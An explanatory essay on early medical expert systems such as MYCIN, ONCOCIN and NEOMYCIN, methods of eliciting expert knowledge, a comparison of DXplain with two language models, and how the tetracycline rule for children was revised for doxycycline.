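The Stanford team had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped developing it in 1978, before the meningitis results appeared in print. This was partly because two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford and money for the medical side of the work had run out. But *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a later chapter of the book, states that the program could have gone into a clinical trial with little extra effort. The team held back because they expected physicians to reject it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

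To use MYCIN, a physician had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other computers at Stanford. The team considered connecting the machines but lacked the resources. When the shared research computer was busy, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Telephoning a specialist was quicker. Most physicians also felt no need for help and seemed satisfied with the antibiotics they chose, although the team had evidence that doctors often chose badly.

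*Major Lessons from This Work* adds professional pride and legal liability to the reasons physicians rarely used the advice. A physician who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, so following unexplained advice is risky. The consultation format also made the program the expert and the physician the one asking for help, and the team found it hard to persuade doctors to accept this.

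Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians what they would want from such a program, on a scale from -2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain its advice highest, at 1.42, followed by access at any time and place, at 1.14. They did not insist on perfection, rating "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" at -0.45. They expected patients to blame the program for mistakes and thought it would raise costs, but on balance they did not expect serious legal or ethical problems.

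The survey is hard to reconcile with MYCIN's own history. MYCIN could explain itself, but that did not get it onto the wards. The typing and effort that the team considered fatal mattered much less to the respondents, who gave 0.35 to "should demand little effort" and 0.26 to spoken commands in place of typing. The questionnaire asked about hypothetical programs, and more than half the respondents had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they were probably more patient with computers than most doctors. Their answers are better evidence of what would make them trust a program than of what they would put up with during a working day.

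In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's builders, and Fred Masarie criticised a style of consultation in which a baffled physician hands over all the patient's data, answers the program's questions and waits passively for a diagnosis. They argued that this wasted the physician's knowledge, since the person who has examined the patient knows things that never get into the computer. They wanted the physician to stay in control and use the program for particular tasks, such as finding which diseases could explain two findings together. QMR worked this way. The 1994 comparison supports their position, because the programs' lists contained useful ideas but needed someone competent to sift them.

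### Two programs that fitted the work

PUFF, the breathing-test program, did enter routine use at the San Francisco hospital where the team had developed it. It received its data directly from the laboratory's instruments, so nobody had to type in a case. It drafted reports that the laboratory had to produce anyway. A physician could check and sign each draft, and no doctor had to interrupt a patient's treatment to consult the program.

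The MYCIN team applied the same reasoning to its next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials. They studied how information moved through Stanford's cancer clinic before designing the program, which went into limited use there in May 1981. The screen imitated the paper form that physicians already filled in at each visit, and completing it took five to seven minutes. Physicians could enter the data in any order, leave most items blank, and change the recommended treatment.

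Even so, the first version of ONCOCIN irritated physicians by interrupting them with extra questions and requiring them to justify trivial changes of dose, such as rounding to a convenient pill size. The team removed both annoyances and added a printer that produced the note for the patient's record. Physicians no longer had to dictate the note, which immediately made the system more attractive. By the time of the book, ONCOCIN still covered only some of the clinic's patients.

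Both programs replaced work that people were already doing, whereas MYCIN added a task. ONCOCIN also had the advantage that the trial protocols already set out much of the knowledge it needed in a structured form.

### DXplain against two language models

DXplain is still in use and now holds more than 2,680 disease profiles. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (2025), Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases based on real patients. As far as the researchers could tell, nobody had published the cases, so the language models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Each system listed 25 possible diagnoses for each case, once with laboratory results and once without.

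| Cases (of 36) with the correct diagnosis | DXplain | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the list, without laboratory data | 20 (56%) | 15 (42%) | 14 (39%) |
| Anywhere on the list, with laboratory data | 26 (72%) | 23 (64%) | 21 (58%) |
| In the top five, without laboratory data | 10 (28%) | 7 (19%) | 10 (28%) |
| In the top five, with laboratory data | 14 (39%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

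The hospital group that owns DXplain announced the result under the headline *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*. The headline overstates the result, since none of the differences was statistically significant. DXplain also had a good deal of human help. Six physicians marked the findings in the case narratives, and two members of the DXplain team, who did not know the diagnoses, translated them into the program's vocabulary. The language models were given the unedited narratives.

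The scores may also depend heavily on how the researchers asked the question. Feldman and colleagues cite a report by Rutledge in which GPT-4 placed the correct diagnosis among its first six in 61 per cent of the same cases. They consider this close to their own 64 per cent, but that figure counts a correct diagnosis anywhere in a list of 25. Their figure for the top five is 36 per cent, and one extra place is unlikely to account for the gap between that and Rutledge's 61 per cent.

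The researchers traced some of DXplain's misses to gaps and errors in its disease profiles. The profile for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, counted long-lasting symptoms too heavily against the diagnosis, so the program ranked it too low for a patient with three weeks of chest pain. DXplain and the language models also missed different patients. Across all versions of the test, DXplain failed to list nine diagnoses, and at least one of the language models found six of them.

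The tested versions of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 date from early 2024, and their developers have long since replaced them, so the table doesn't show how DXplain compares with current models. More recent work mostly compares language models with doctors. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), studies often find that the models diagnose as well as physicians, and sometimes better. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) says the open question is whether the models' output stays correct and useful once clinicians work with it. MYCIN's developers had also got stuck at the stage of clinical use.

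A 1999 study using the same 36 cases had measured something closer to that. According to Feldman and colleagues, it tested students, residents and senior physicians before and after they consulted one of two older diagnostic programs. The participants' lists of diagnoses improved, and the students' improved most. All of these tests used full case summaries written by clinicians, which a patient typing questions at home cannot provide.

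Feldman and colleagues would like to combine the two technologies. In preliminary work, they found that a language model could read a case narrative and convert its findings into DXplain's vocabulary. This would spare physicians most of the data entry that had kept MYCIN from being used on the wards.

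## How did knowledge engineers draw out what experts knew?

Before any of these programs could advise a physician, someone had to get specialists to explain how they reached their decisions. Knowledge engineers call this knowledge elicitation. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the MYCIN book, the hardest part is at the start, when the engineer helps the expert name the field's concepts and work out how they relate. The engineer knows far less about the subject than the expert, and the words an expert uses to explain it to a novice are probably too crude for solving difficult cases.

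Once the MYCIN team had settled the basic concepts, they built up the rules by repeating a loop of six steps:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that the advice is still consistent.
4. If an old case goes wrong, the engineer discusses it with the expert and they return to step 1.
5. The expert tries new cases until one exposes a problem.
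6. If a substantial number of new cases expose none, they stop. Otherwise they return to step 1.

The loop worked, but the team considered its slowness a key problem in building an expert system. They wrote software to speed it up, including tools that ran a library of test cases overnight and recorded every piece of advice that had changed.

They had also expected experts to write new rules without looking at the old ones or learning how the engine would use them, but this proved too optimistic. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mainly because they found it hard to choose a certainty factor in isolation. They could more easily judge that a new piece of evidence was stronger than one they had already rated and weaker than another.

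### Repairing a rule while looking at a failed case

TEIRESIAS, a program that Randall Davis wrote at Stanford, let an expert carry out much of the loop without an engineer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session from December 1975. MYCIN had named E. coli and Pseudomonas as the likely causes of a blood infection. The user replied that Pseudomonas was wrong and that Klebsiella pneumoniae and a type of Proteus were missing.

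TEIRESIAS displayed RULE184, the rule behind the wrong answer. The rule gave weak support to Pseudomonas if the organism was a gram-negative rod that could grow with or without oxygen and its family was unknown. The user said that the rule was correct but should not have applied, because MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then listed two rules that could have identified the family and marked the condition each had failed on. The user considered both rules sound and agreed that neither applied to this patient. A rule had to be missing, so the program prompted the user for one that would identify the family in this case.

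The user typed a rule with two conditions: that the infection was a primary bacteremia (a blood infection with no known source elsewhere in the body) and that the culture came from a normally sterile site. TEIRESIAS misread each condition as two, and the user corrected it with a simple editor. TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with existing ones and found that most rules about an organism's family that mentioned the infection and the site also mentioned where the organism had entered the body. It proposed adding the condition that the organism had entered through the gut, as recorded for this patient, and the user accepted. TEIRESIAS asked for the reason for the new rule, stored it with the author's name and the date, and reran the case. The new rule removed all three errors because it stopped RULE184 from applying and allowed another rule to identify the two missing organisms.

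Davis argued that a question about a failed case is much easier for an expert to answer than a general one. An expert asked what matters about patients in general may not know where to start. With a failed case, the expert can see the mistake, the facts and the reasoning that led to the mistake, and only has to state the knowledge the program lacks.

The session was a staged demonstration, however. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and he is listed as the user in the printout. The infectious disease specialists on the project never used the complete program routinely. TEIRESIAS also depended on the engine and the basic concepts already being right, so it could not help with the difficult first stage. Another risk was that its suggestions could make a rule too narrow, as when the one about the gut narrowed the expert's rule to fit the pattern of older rules and a detail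 that happened to be true of one patient. Ripple-down rules, a later method, also relied on corrections to failed cases but handled the scope of each correction differently.

### Interviews, thinking aloud and remembered incidents

Many researchers worked on elicitation in the 1980s. The *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986), from a meeting in Banff, Canada, list 42 papers on topics from automated interviewing to experts' biases. Shadbolt's *Eliciting Expertise*, a practical guide with many examples from geology, distinguishes natural methods, in which experts talk or work much as they normally would, from contrived methods, which set them an unfamiliar task.

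Most engineers began with an interview. In Shadbolt's structured version, the expert spends about ten minutes outlining the task, its possible outcomes, the variables that affect them and the main rules that connect the two. The engineer then goes through the rules with a fixed set of questions:

- "Why would you do that?" turns a statement into a rule.
- "Is that always the case?" finds out how general the rule is.
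- Asking what would happen if a condition were false produces rules for the opposite situation.
- Asking about an unusual case brings out exceptions.

In one interview, a geologist said that he would look at a rock's grain size. When the engineer asked why, the geologist explained that coarse crystals form when rock cools slowly deep underground, which gave the rule "if the grain size is large, the rock is plutonic". Asking fixed questions also produces a transcript that is fairly easy to turn into rules. But interviews capture only what experts can put into words, and experts sometimes give false reasons for sound decisions.

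In protocol analysis, the engineer records an expert solving a problem while thinking aloud, then goes through the transcript for facts, inferences and the order of the steps. If talking disturbs the work, a second expert can provide the commentary, or the first can comment on a recording afterwards. The method shows when an expert uses a piece of knowledge, and it can reveal differences between what experts do and what they say they do.

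In one of Shadbolt's think-aloud transcripts, a geologist picks up a specimen, notices its large crystals and almost immediately calls it Shap granite, because "everybody's seen" it. He then describes the pink feldspar, clear quartz and flakes of black mica. An engineer could write a rule from those details, but the geologist seems to have recognised the rock before he mentioned most of them. Thinking aloud is also tiring, and it can interfere with automatic skills, as when a driver tries to attend to every movement. Each session covers so few cases that general rules are hard to derive.

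Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method for fast-moving work such as firefighting and acute medical care. The expert recalls a real incident that required a difficult decision, and the interviewer takes them back through it three times. On the first pass, they build a timeline and mark each decision. On the second, the interviewer asks what the expert saw, heard or smelled, what they were trying to achieve and which other options they considered. On the third, the interviewer asks what would have happened if the facts had been different, or where a novice would have gone wrong. A session lasts about two hours.

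This method can recover cues that an expert would leave out of a general account, and it covers rare emergencies that an observer might wait months to see. But it depends on memory, and Shadbolt found that experts with heavy workloads sometimes merged several incidents and became confused when asked for a timeline. When work is split among many people, an expert may never have learned whether their judgement was right.

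### Ladders, cards and restricted information

Laddering builds a hierarchy of concepts. The engineer starts with one item and moves down by asking for examples of it, across by asking for alternatives, and up by asking what several items have in common. The engineer also asks for the key difference between neighbouring items. In the geology example, the expert distinguished dolerite from granodiorite by the amount of quartz, and the engineer drew a hierarchy with grain size and quartz content as its main branches. Laddering suits fields with a clear structure, but the engineer must make choices that the expert may not notice, such as whether "coarse-grained" is a class of rocks or a property of each rock.

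For a card sort, the engineer writes concept names on cards and asks the expert to sort them into piles, label the piles, and then sort the cards again on a different basis. One geologist sorted 18 rocks seven times, by grain size, colour, how the rock had formed, olivine, quartz, silica and density. The engineer can turn the piles directly into rules. The rule for andesite had seven conditions, some of them redundant, because a fine grain already implied that the rock had formed at the surface. The results also reveal gaps. Dunite, lherzolite and peridotite were in the same pile in all seven sorts, so the engineer still had to ask how geologists tell them apart. Card sorting is quick and works with pictures such as X-rays, but experts may oversimplify, or change the meaning of a category halfway through.

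Shadbolt's examples show why engineers were wise to use more than one method. The card sort puts dacite among the fine-grained rocks, but the ladder classes it as medium-grained. Dacite is a volcanic rock and usually fine-grained, so the ladder is probably wrong. If an engineer had used only the ladder, its rule for dacite would have looked as sound as the others.

In the limited-information task, the engineer has a case in mind and tells the expert almost nothing about it, so the expert has to ask for each fact, as in a game of twenty questions. In one session, a specialist in lighting for factory inspection asked about the industry, the size of the object, how many surfaces the inspector had to check, the fault and finally the colour of the material. The fault was pencil marks on dark wood, which led to the rule that a black fault on a dark object causes a contrast problem.

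The order of the expert's questions is as useful as the rule. Expert systems often collected the right facts in an order that no specialist would have chosen, so users accepted the systems less readily and found their explanations harder to follow. The method has drawbacks: the engineer must know enough to answer sensibly, experts often feel uncomfortable, and each session shows how the expert handles just one case.

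### A small repertory grid

The repertory grid came from George Kelly's work on personality in the 1950s. It reveals the distinctions people use to organise a subject, including some they would not think to mention.

Suppose an engineer shows a lung specialist the names of three diseases, asthma, emphysema and pneumonia, and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. She chooses asthma and emphysema because both make it hard to breathe out. Her answer becomes a construct, a scale that runs here from 1 for marked obstruction to 5 for none. She rates all the diseases in the set on this scale, including a fourth, pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Pairing asthma with pneumonia gives a second construct, because the lungs can recover from an attack of either, whereas emphysema does permanent damage. Pairing emphysema with pneumonia gives a third, because both hinder the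 passage of gas into the blood. With invented ratings, her grid might look like this:

| Construct (1 to 5) | Asthma | Emphysema | Pneumonia | Fibrosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstructed airways to clear airways | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lungs can recover to permanent damage | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Normal diffusion to impaired diffusion | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

A program can now compare the columns. Emphysema and fibrosis differ by four points on the first construct and agree on the other two. Since the largest possible difference is 12 points, they are 67 per cent similar, more than any other pair. The specialist would probably object, because she considers them very different diseases. When the engineer asks what separates them, she might answer that emphysema enlarges the lungs and fibrosis shrinks them. If she rates them 1 and 5 on this fourth construct, their similarity falls to 50 per cent. The engineer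 has also learned that lung capacity matters. It is one of the four conditions in PUFF's rule for emphysema.

Grids took so long to fill in and analyse by hand that researchers wrote programs to do it. In Shadbolt's example, an expert rated the planets on seven constructs. The program grouped Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune together at about 80 per cent similarity, recovering the class of gas giants although nobody had named it. It also generated the rule that big planets have rings and small ones do not, which is correct for seven of the eight planets it checked. An expert still has to decide whether such a pattern is a law or a coincidence, and a grid does not show the order in which to use the knowledge.

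### Which methods produced the most?

Few engineers tested these methods against one another. *Methodological preliminaries to the development of an expert system* (Hoffman, 1984) was an early attempt. It compared four ways of studying specialists who interpret aerial photographs: their standard procedure for analysing terrain, a structured interview, a limited-information task in which they had no maps or other context, and a set of unusually difficult photographs.

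The four methods yielded different amounts and kinds of information, and Hoffman judged them partly by efficiency. The standard procedure was systematic but very slow, and its written records contained little of the interpreters' reasoning. That reasoning could go well beyond the image, as when an expert used the climate and the pattern of ponds and vegetation in one photograph to predict which bacterial infections troops sent there would be likely to catch.

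A group at the University of Nottingham ran the most systematic experiments, which Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999) review in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*. In the main series, each participant did either an interview or protocol analysis, followed by either laddering or a card sort. The researchers tested 32 geology students in 1987 and 32 geography students in 1988. They then tested practising archaeologists, eight of them experts on flint tools and eight on pottery. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990) reported that study in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*.

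The researchers translated all the results into if-then statements in plain English. They then divided the number of statements by the total minutes spent on the session and the translation. Suppose a card sort and a think-aloud session each take an hour and yield 60 statements. If translating the card sort takes half an hour and translating the think-aloud transcript takes three hours, the card sort yields 0.67 statements a minute and the think-aloud session yields 0.25.

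Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four methods, but it still produced a lot of knowledge in total, some of it hard to get any other way. Laddering and card sorting did well, and they tended to pick up knowledge that interviews and protocols had missed. The efficiency measure counts a trivial condition and a life-saving one equally, so it is a reasonable guide to the effort a method takes but a poor guide to the value of what it finds. Most of the tasks also involved identifying or classifying things, which suits laddering and card sorting. The expert groups were very small, with eight archaeologists in each field and four combinations of methods, but their results broadly agreed with the students'.

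The researchers could compare the students' rules with a standard from their teachers. Together, the rules from the 32 geology students covered the subject well, but each student's rules covered only about 30 per cent of it. The students rarely misidentified a rock, so their rules were incomplete mainly because a single session did not bring out all the knowledge they used. There is usually no such standard for practising experts, so an engineer cannot tell how much is missing.

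Burton and colleagues also tried the methods on people who knew nothing about the subject, and they produced plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. An engineer who is new to a field therefore cannot judge a source's expertise by how sensible the rules look, and has to test the rules on cases.

### Matching the method to the expert

Shadbolt distinguishes three types of expert. Academics like general principles and explain them fluently, but may be remote from everyday problems. Practitioners think in terms of cases and often work by rules of thumb they have never stated. Those he calls "samurai" simply perform, and tend to turn an elicitation session into a demonstration of their skill. Interviews should therefore suit academics better than practitioners, who will probably say more when asked about a particular case. With a samurai, the engineer may have to watch the expert at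 work. This typology comes from experience rather than experiment.

The Nottingham group found some differences between people. In the 1987 study, laddering took more effort with people who had trouble finding a simple shape hidden in a larger pattern. In a later study, introverts took longer to interview than extroverts but produced more rules. These findings are not a firm basis for choosing experts, but they suggest that a poor session may result from a bad match between person and method.

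In 1987, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues tried a structured interview, twenty questions and a card sort on industrial lighting in *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*. According to Shadbolt, the work showed that an expert's opinion of a technique was no guide to its value. Experts often felt they were doing badly at the artificial tasks, even though these could yield as much as an ordinary interview or more.

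### Modelling the task before collecting rules

By the mid-1980s some researchers doubted that better ways of collecting rules would be enough. The engineer building MYCIN added rules as the expert thought of them and recorded little about the part each one played in the reasoning. In 1985 William Clancey reanalysed MYCIN and similar programs and found a common pattern, which he named heuristic classification.

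Shadbolt illustrates the pattern with simplified medical rules. A program first turns measurements into general findings, so a temperature above 101 degrees Fahrenheit becomes a fever. It then matches the findings to a broad class of solution, such as a gram-negative infection. Finally, it refines the class to a specific answer, such as E. coli. A bank assessing a borrower could follow the same three steps with different facts. An engineer who recognises the pattern knows to ask for the measurements that matter, the findings they support, the broad classes, and what separates the members of each class.

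KADS, which Bob Wielinga, Joost Breuker and their colleagues developed at the University of Amsterdam, made this kind of analysis the starting point. Its successor, CommonKADS, became the leading method of its type. Engineers who use it describe the expertise in separate layers before they write any code:

- The domain layer contains the concepts and facts, for example that E. coli is a gram-negative organism.
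- The inference layer contains the kinds of reasoning step that use those facts, such as matching findings to a class of infection.
- The task layer sets the goals and the order of the steps, for example whether to start from the patient's data or from a suspected disease.

Shadbolt adds strategic knowledge, such as what to do when data are missing or a first solution fails. In MYCIN, the decision to work backwards from the goal belongs in the task layer. Physicians who disliked the order of MYCIN's questions were objecting to that layer and might have agreed with the medical facts.

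Engineers following KADS were also supposed to analyse what they had collected before collecting more, and to consider early on who would use the program. Supporters of KADS thought of the knowledge base as a model that the engineer and the expert build for a purpose, and no longer believed that an engineer could simply extract finished rules from an expert's head.

The approach spread with very little testing. In 1995 Corbridge, Major and Shadbolt published an experiment in which knowledge engineers had three hours to build a knowledge base from two transcripts about the diagnosis of lung diseases. Of the 55 who had agreed to take part, 29 returned usable work. Some had a detailed model of diagnosis, based on real medical cases from the same field. Others had only a general scheme that divided knowledge into strategy, task and domain, and the rest had no model at all. Shadbolt and colleagues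 give the average results:

| Guidance | Engineers | Diseases identified | Available knowledge extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 75% | 41% |
| Detailed model of diagnosis | 9 | 55% | 34% |
| General scheme | 9 | 50% | 28% |

The engineers without a model did best, which was awkward for Shadbolt and colleagues, who were prominent supporters of modelling. They suggested that an unfamiliar model might slow people down at first and help later. The general-scheme group also included fewer people currently working in the field. The engineers worked from completed transcripts, so they could not use a model to decide what to ask an expert, which is probably where a model helps most. The experiment therefore does not refute KADS, but by 1999 nobody had repeated it.

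A larger comparison, Sisyphus III, was also inconclusive. Its organisers asked research groups to build a system for classifying rocks, keep a record of their work and submit the system for scoring. Few groups took part, and most of those did not keep the records. Shadbolt and colleagues blamed a lack of funding and fear of public failure.

### When experts write for a language model

Developers of language-model advisors also need experts' knowledge, and they often ask experts to write it down as prompt instructions, scoring criteria, or example answers. The expert then does part of the knowledge engineer's job, and no one asks the expert follow-up questions.

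Suppose a physician writes the criterion that a reply about chest pain should tell the patient to call an ambulance. An engineer would ask whether it always should. The physician might then exclude a healthy 20-year-old whose chest muscles are sore after exercise, and would have to say which symptoms would still justify an ambulance. An example answer written by the physician records her advice but not the facts she would have asked for before giving it. A limited-information task would record those facts and the order in which she asked for them.

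The 30 per cent coverage in the 1987 experiment is a reason to gather criteria from several experts and by more than one method. The figure came from students identifying rocks, so a developer cannot use it to decide how many physicians to ask.

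## What was lost between the expert and the rule?

A rule can pass every test case and still leave out most of what the expert knew about it. One of MYCIN's shortest rules became the standard example: if the patient is less than eight years old, do not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. William Clancey came across it soon after he joined the project in 1975. He recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct. He began to ask in what sense a program with only the rule could be reasoning.

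### The reason behind the tetracycline rule

Clancey set out the reason step by step in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. Tetracycline binds to (chelates) the calcium in growing bones and teeth, and the deposits permanently discolour the teeth. People do not want blackened teeth, so doctors avoid giving the drug to children. MYCIN's rule kept only the first and last steps, the child's age and the ban.

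For most patients the missing steps make no difference. They are the same every time, so a physician doesn't need to go through them. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, very often they could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they plainly had not been reasoning from those justifications. MYCIN also gave good advice without the steps.

The reason behind a rule matters when a child has a dangerous infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. A physician who knows that the rule against giving children tetracycline exists to prevent stained teeth can weigh that harm against the child's life and prescribe the drug. MYCIN would remove tetracycline from its list and, if the physician asked why, display the rule. An engineer could add an exception for life-threatening infections, but somebody has to think of each exception beforehand,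 and that requires knowing the reason for the rule.

Some cases fall outside the rules. Coccidioides, a fungus that can cause meningitis, lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, so doctors who suspect it ask whether the patient has been there. In the 1970s, cases appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the valley, because unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Physicians who understood how people catch the disease could work this out, but a program that contained only a rule linking the valley to the infection could not.

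### What happened to the rule

Paediatricians have since revised the rule for one tetracycline, doxycycline, and they knew where to look because they knew the mechanism. *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives* (Machuca-Portillo, Suárez-Marchena and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early drugs stained the teeth of 23 to 92 per cent of exposed infants and young children, depending on the study. In 1970 a warning against use in children under eight went onto the label of every drug in the class, including doxycycline, which had come onto the market three years earlier and binds calcium less readily than the early drugs.

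Only a doctor who knew about calcium as well as the rule had grounds to investigate whether doxycycline should be treated differently. In 2013 researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Indian Health Service began to examine children who had taken short courses of doxycycline before age eight. According to the CDC, dentists who did not know which children had taken the drug found no difference in staining, tooth colour or enamel. The American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in 2018 that courses of up to 21 days were safe at any age.

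The evidence is still limited. Machuca-Portillo and colleagues found only six eligible studies of the newer drugs, three of them with a comparison group. Pooling those three gave an increase in staining of 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 1.5-point decrease to a 2.8-point increase, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. But even the top of that range is far below the rates for the older drugs, and the illness being treated can be fatal.

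Doxycycline is the most effective drug for Rocky Mountain spotted fever. The disease kills more than a fifth of untreated patients, and half of those deaths occur within about eight days of the first symptoms. In a 2012 survey reported by the CDC, 80 per cent of clinicians chose doxycycline for a suspected case in a patient over eight, but only 35 per cent chose it for a younger child. Children under ten made up less than 6 per cent of cases but 22 per cent of deaths. The CDC thinks concern about the drug's effect on teeth may have contributed to this disproportionate share of deaths, though the figures cannot show how much.

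Those clinicians were doing what MYCIN would have done, even though any pharmacology textbook could have given them the mechanism, which shows that recording a reason does not ensure that anyone consults it. Practice has since changed. *Increased usage of doxycycline for young children with Lyme disease* reports that two-thirds of the children in a study at several hospitals received the drug, and that its use rose substantially between 2015 and 2023, with the largest increase in those under eight. A paediatric drug reference from Unbound Medicine now prints the old caution alongside the exception for short courses.

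The mechanism could not have settled the matter without the dentists, because weaker binding might still have stained teeth. But because researchers knew the mechanism, they had a specific reason to doubt that the ban should cover the whole class, and they knew what to measure.

### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, sorted what was missing from MYCIN's rules into three kinds of knowledge. He used the same scheme to classify what physicians told him when he interrupted them and asked why. For the tetracycline rule, it works out like this:

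- Strategy is the plan that brings the rule to mind at the right moment. A physician considers reasons against a drug when choosing treatment, and would not open a consultation about a four-year-old by ruling out tetracycline.
- Structure is the set of categories that the plan uses. Age belongs with pregnancy among the facts about a patient that can rule out a drug, and other reasons depend on the infection.
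- Support is the justification, here the chelation of calcium and the dislike of discoloured teeth.

MYCIN did have some strategy and structure, but its builders had left both implicit in the wording and order of the rules. One rule said that if the patient had bacterial meningitis, was over 17 and was an alcoholic, the cause might be pneumococcus. Alcoholism is evidence for that organism because it weakens the body's defences and lets bacteria from the mouth reach the lungs. The rule's author put the age condition first only to stop the program asking whether a child drank. The rule presents age and alcoholism in the same way, so neither the program nor a new engineer could tell that only alcoholism was evidence for the diagnosis.

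Other features of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. In one printed consultation it asked about a crowded home, then alcohol, then whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, then two ear and throat conditions, then removal of the spleen. The questions about alcohol and the spleen both concerned pneumococcus, but three others came between them because the program tried its rules in the order in which people had typed them in. A physician who wanted to learn how to think about meningitis would have found no logic in that sequence.

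The support for a rule has no natural end. One can ask why chelation happens, then which molecules take part, and soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a pattern they already accept. Most readers stop at discoloured teeth because they know that doctors avoid drugs with bad effects, and they don't ask why people object to black teeth. How far an explanation should go therefore depends on the reader, so a builder cannot choose one depth that suits everyone.

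### A tutor that rejected a good answer

Clancey's attempt to teach from the rules revealed these gaps. His program GUIDON, which was running by early 1979, gave medical students a case, let them ask for facts and propose organisms, and compared their reasoning with MYCIN's. About 200 further rules governed the tutoring. They were general enough that the team could swap in a structural engineering knowledge base in about an hour.

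GUIDON also added notes to the medical rules. Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* reproduces the entry for a rule that links severe burns to the bacterium Pseudomonas in meningitis, with a factor of 0.5. The entry includes a description of how bacteria colonise a burn over the first five days, a reference to a 1971 journal article, the name of the specialist who wrote the rule and the date he last changed it. The note ends with a warning that Pseudomonas infection is often fatal, which the factor of 0.5 does not reflect. GUIDON stored the explanation as fixed text, so it could show students the text but could not use it to decide when to set the rule aside.

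In one session, a student cited a 34-year-old patient's age as evidence that Neisseria might be causing the meningitis. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for that conclusion, even though MYCIN had a rule that pointed to Neisseria in patients between 15 and 55. The rule had other conditions that the program had not yet established, and GUIDON could not identify age as the one that mattered medically. The student had jumped to a reasonable hypothesis from partial information, as doctors do, whereas MYCIN worked down from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis before it considered any organism.

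### NEOMYCIN puts the strategy in the open

Clancey and Reed Letsinger started again in 1980 with Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known for his teaching. They taped interviews and classes and found that he often gave advice that had no medical terms in it and applied to a sore throat as well as to a headache. He told students to ask general questions before specific ones, and to consider both common causes and serious ones that might be uncommon.

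The resulting program, NEOMYCIN, kept this procedure separate from the medical facts. Its general rules had it investigate the common causes of a suspected disease first, then the unusual ones. For suspected bacterial meningitis, it looked up the causes labelled unusual in its medical knowledge, found listeria and two groups of gut bacteria, and investigated each in turn. Before asking about a low white cell count, it asked the broader question of whether anything had weakened the patient's defences. It could then explain a question by citing the general plan as well as the medical link.

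Separating the layers was slow because MYCIN's original authors had to spend many hours helping the team work out what each condition in its rules was for. The diagnostic plan was also based mainly on one teacher, Beckett. Clancey reports that Beckett's best student obviously followed the plan, which shows that someone can learn it, but Clancey does not claim that physicians consciously run through such general statements.

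NEOMYCIN did little to solve the tetracycline problem. The team concentrated on strategy and structure and tried to keep physicians' explanations out of what Clancey called "the bottomless pit of support". This was partly justified, because causal knowledge often doesn't help in ordinary diagnosis. A physician cannot observe most of the steps by which bacteria reached the brain and infers them only after making the diagnosis. But in a case where a rule should be broken, the physician needs to know the reason for it.

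### What a justification can and cannot prove

Clancey first thought of the support layer as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In his 1993 notes, he instead calls it a design rationale, a record of why the builders chose this version. That record should include what was wrong with the previous version in use. People can produce any number of arguments for or against a rule as circumstances change, so a good argument for a rule does not prove it right. He still thought the framework itself had held up.

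The history of doxycycline fits the later view. Calcium binding was a true and well-documented reason for the 1970 warning, but the warning was still too broad for doxycycline. A design rationale for the present rule would include the drug's weak calcium binding and the fact that the earlier wording had led clinicians to withhold the best treatment from young children. It would also include the dental study that prompted the change and the 21-day limit. A later reviewer would then know which new finding should reopen the question.

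Clancey also warned that spelling out more conditions makes advice harder to apply. Suppose a program's rule is simply to ask general questions first, and an engineer limits it to the exact circumstances in which that is wise, such as when time is short and the finding is rare. The program now needs data on how rare the finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. If nobody supplies those facts, it won't apply the rule even when doing so would have helped.

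### Can experts say how they decide?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the expert knows the reason and the engineer failed to write it down. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, questioned whether people can observe their own reasoning at all. They argued that when people explain a judgement, they usually work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement and report that, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds.

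In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have influenced them, virtually all the shoppers denied it.

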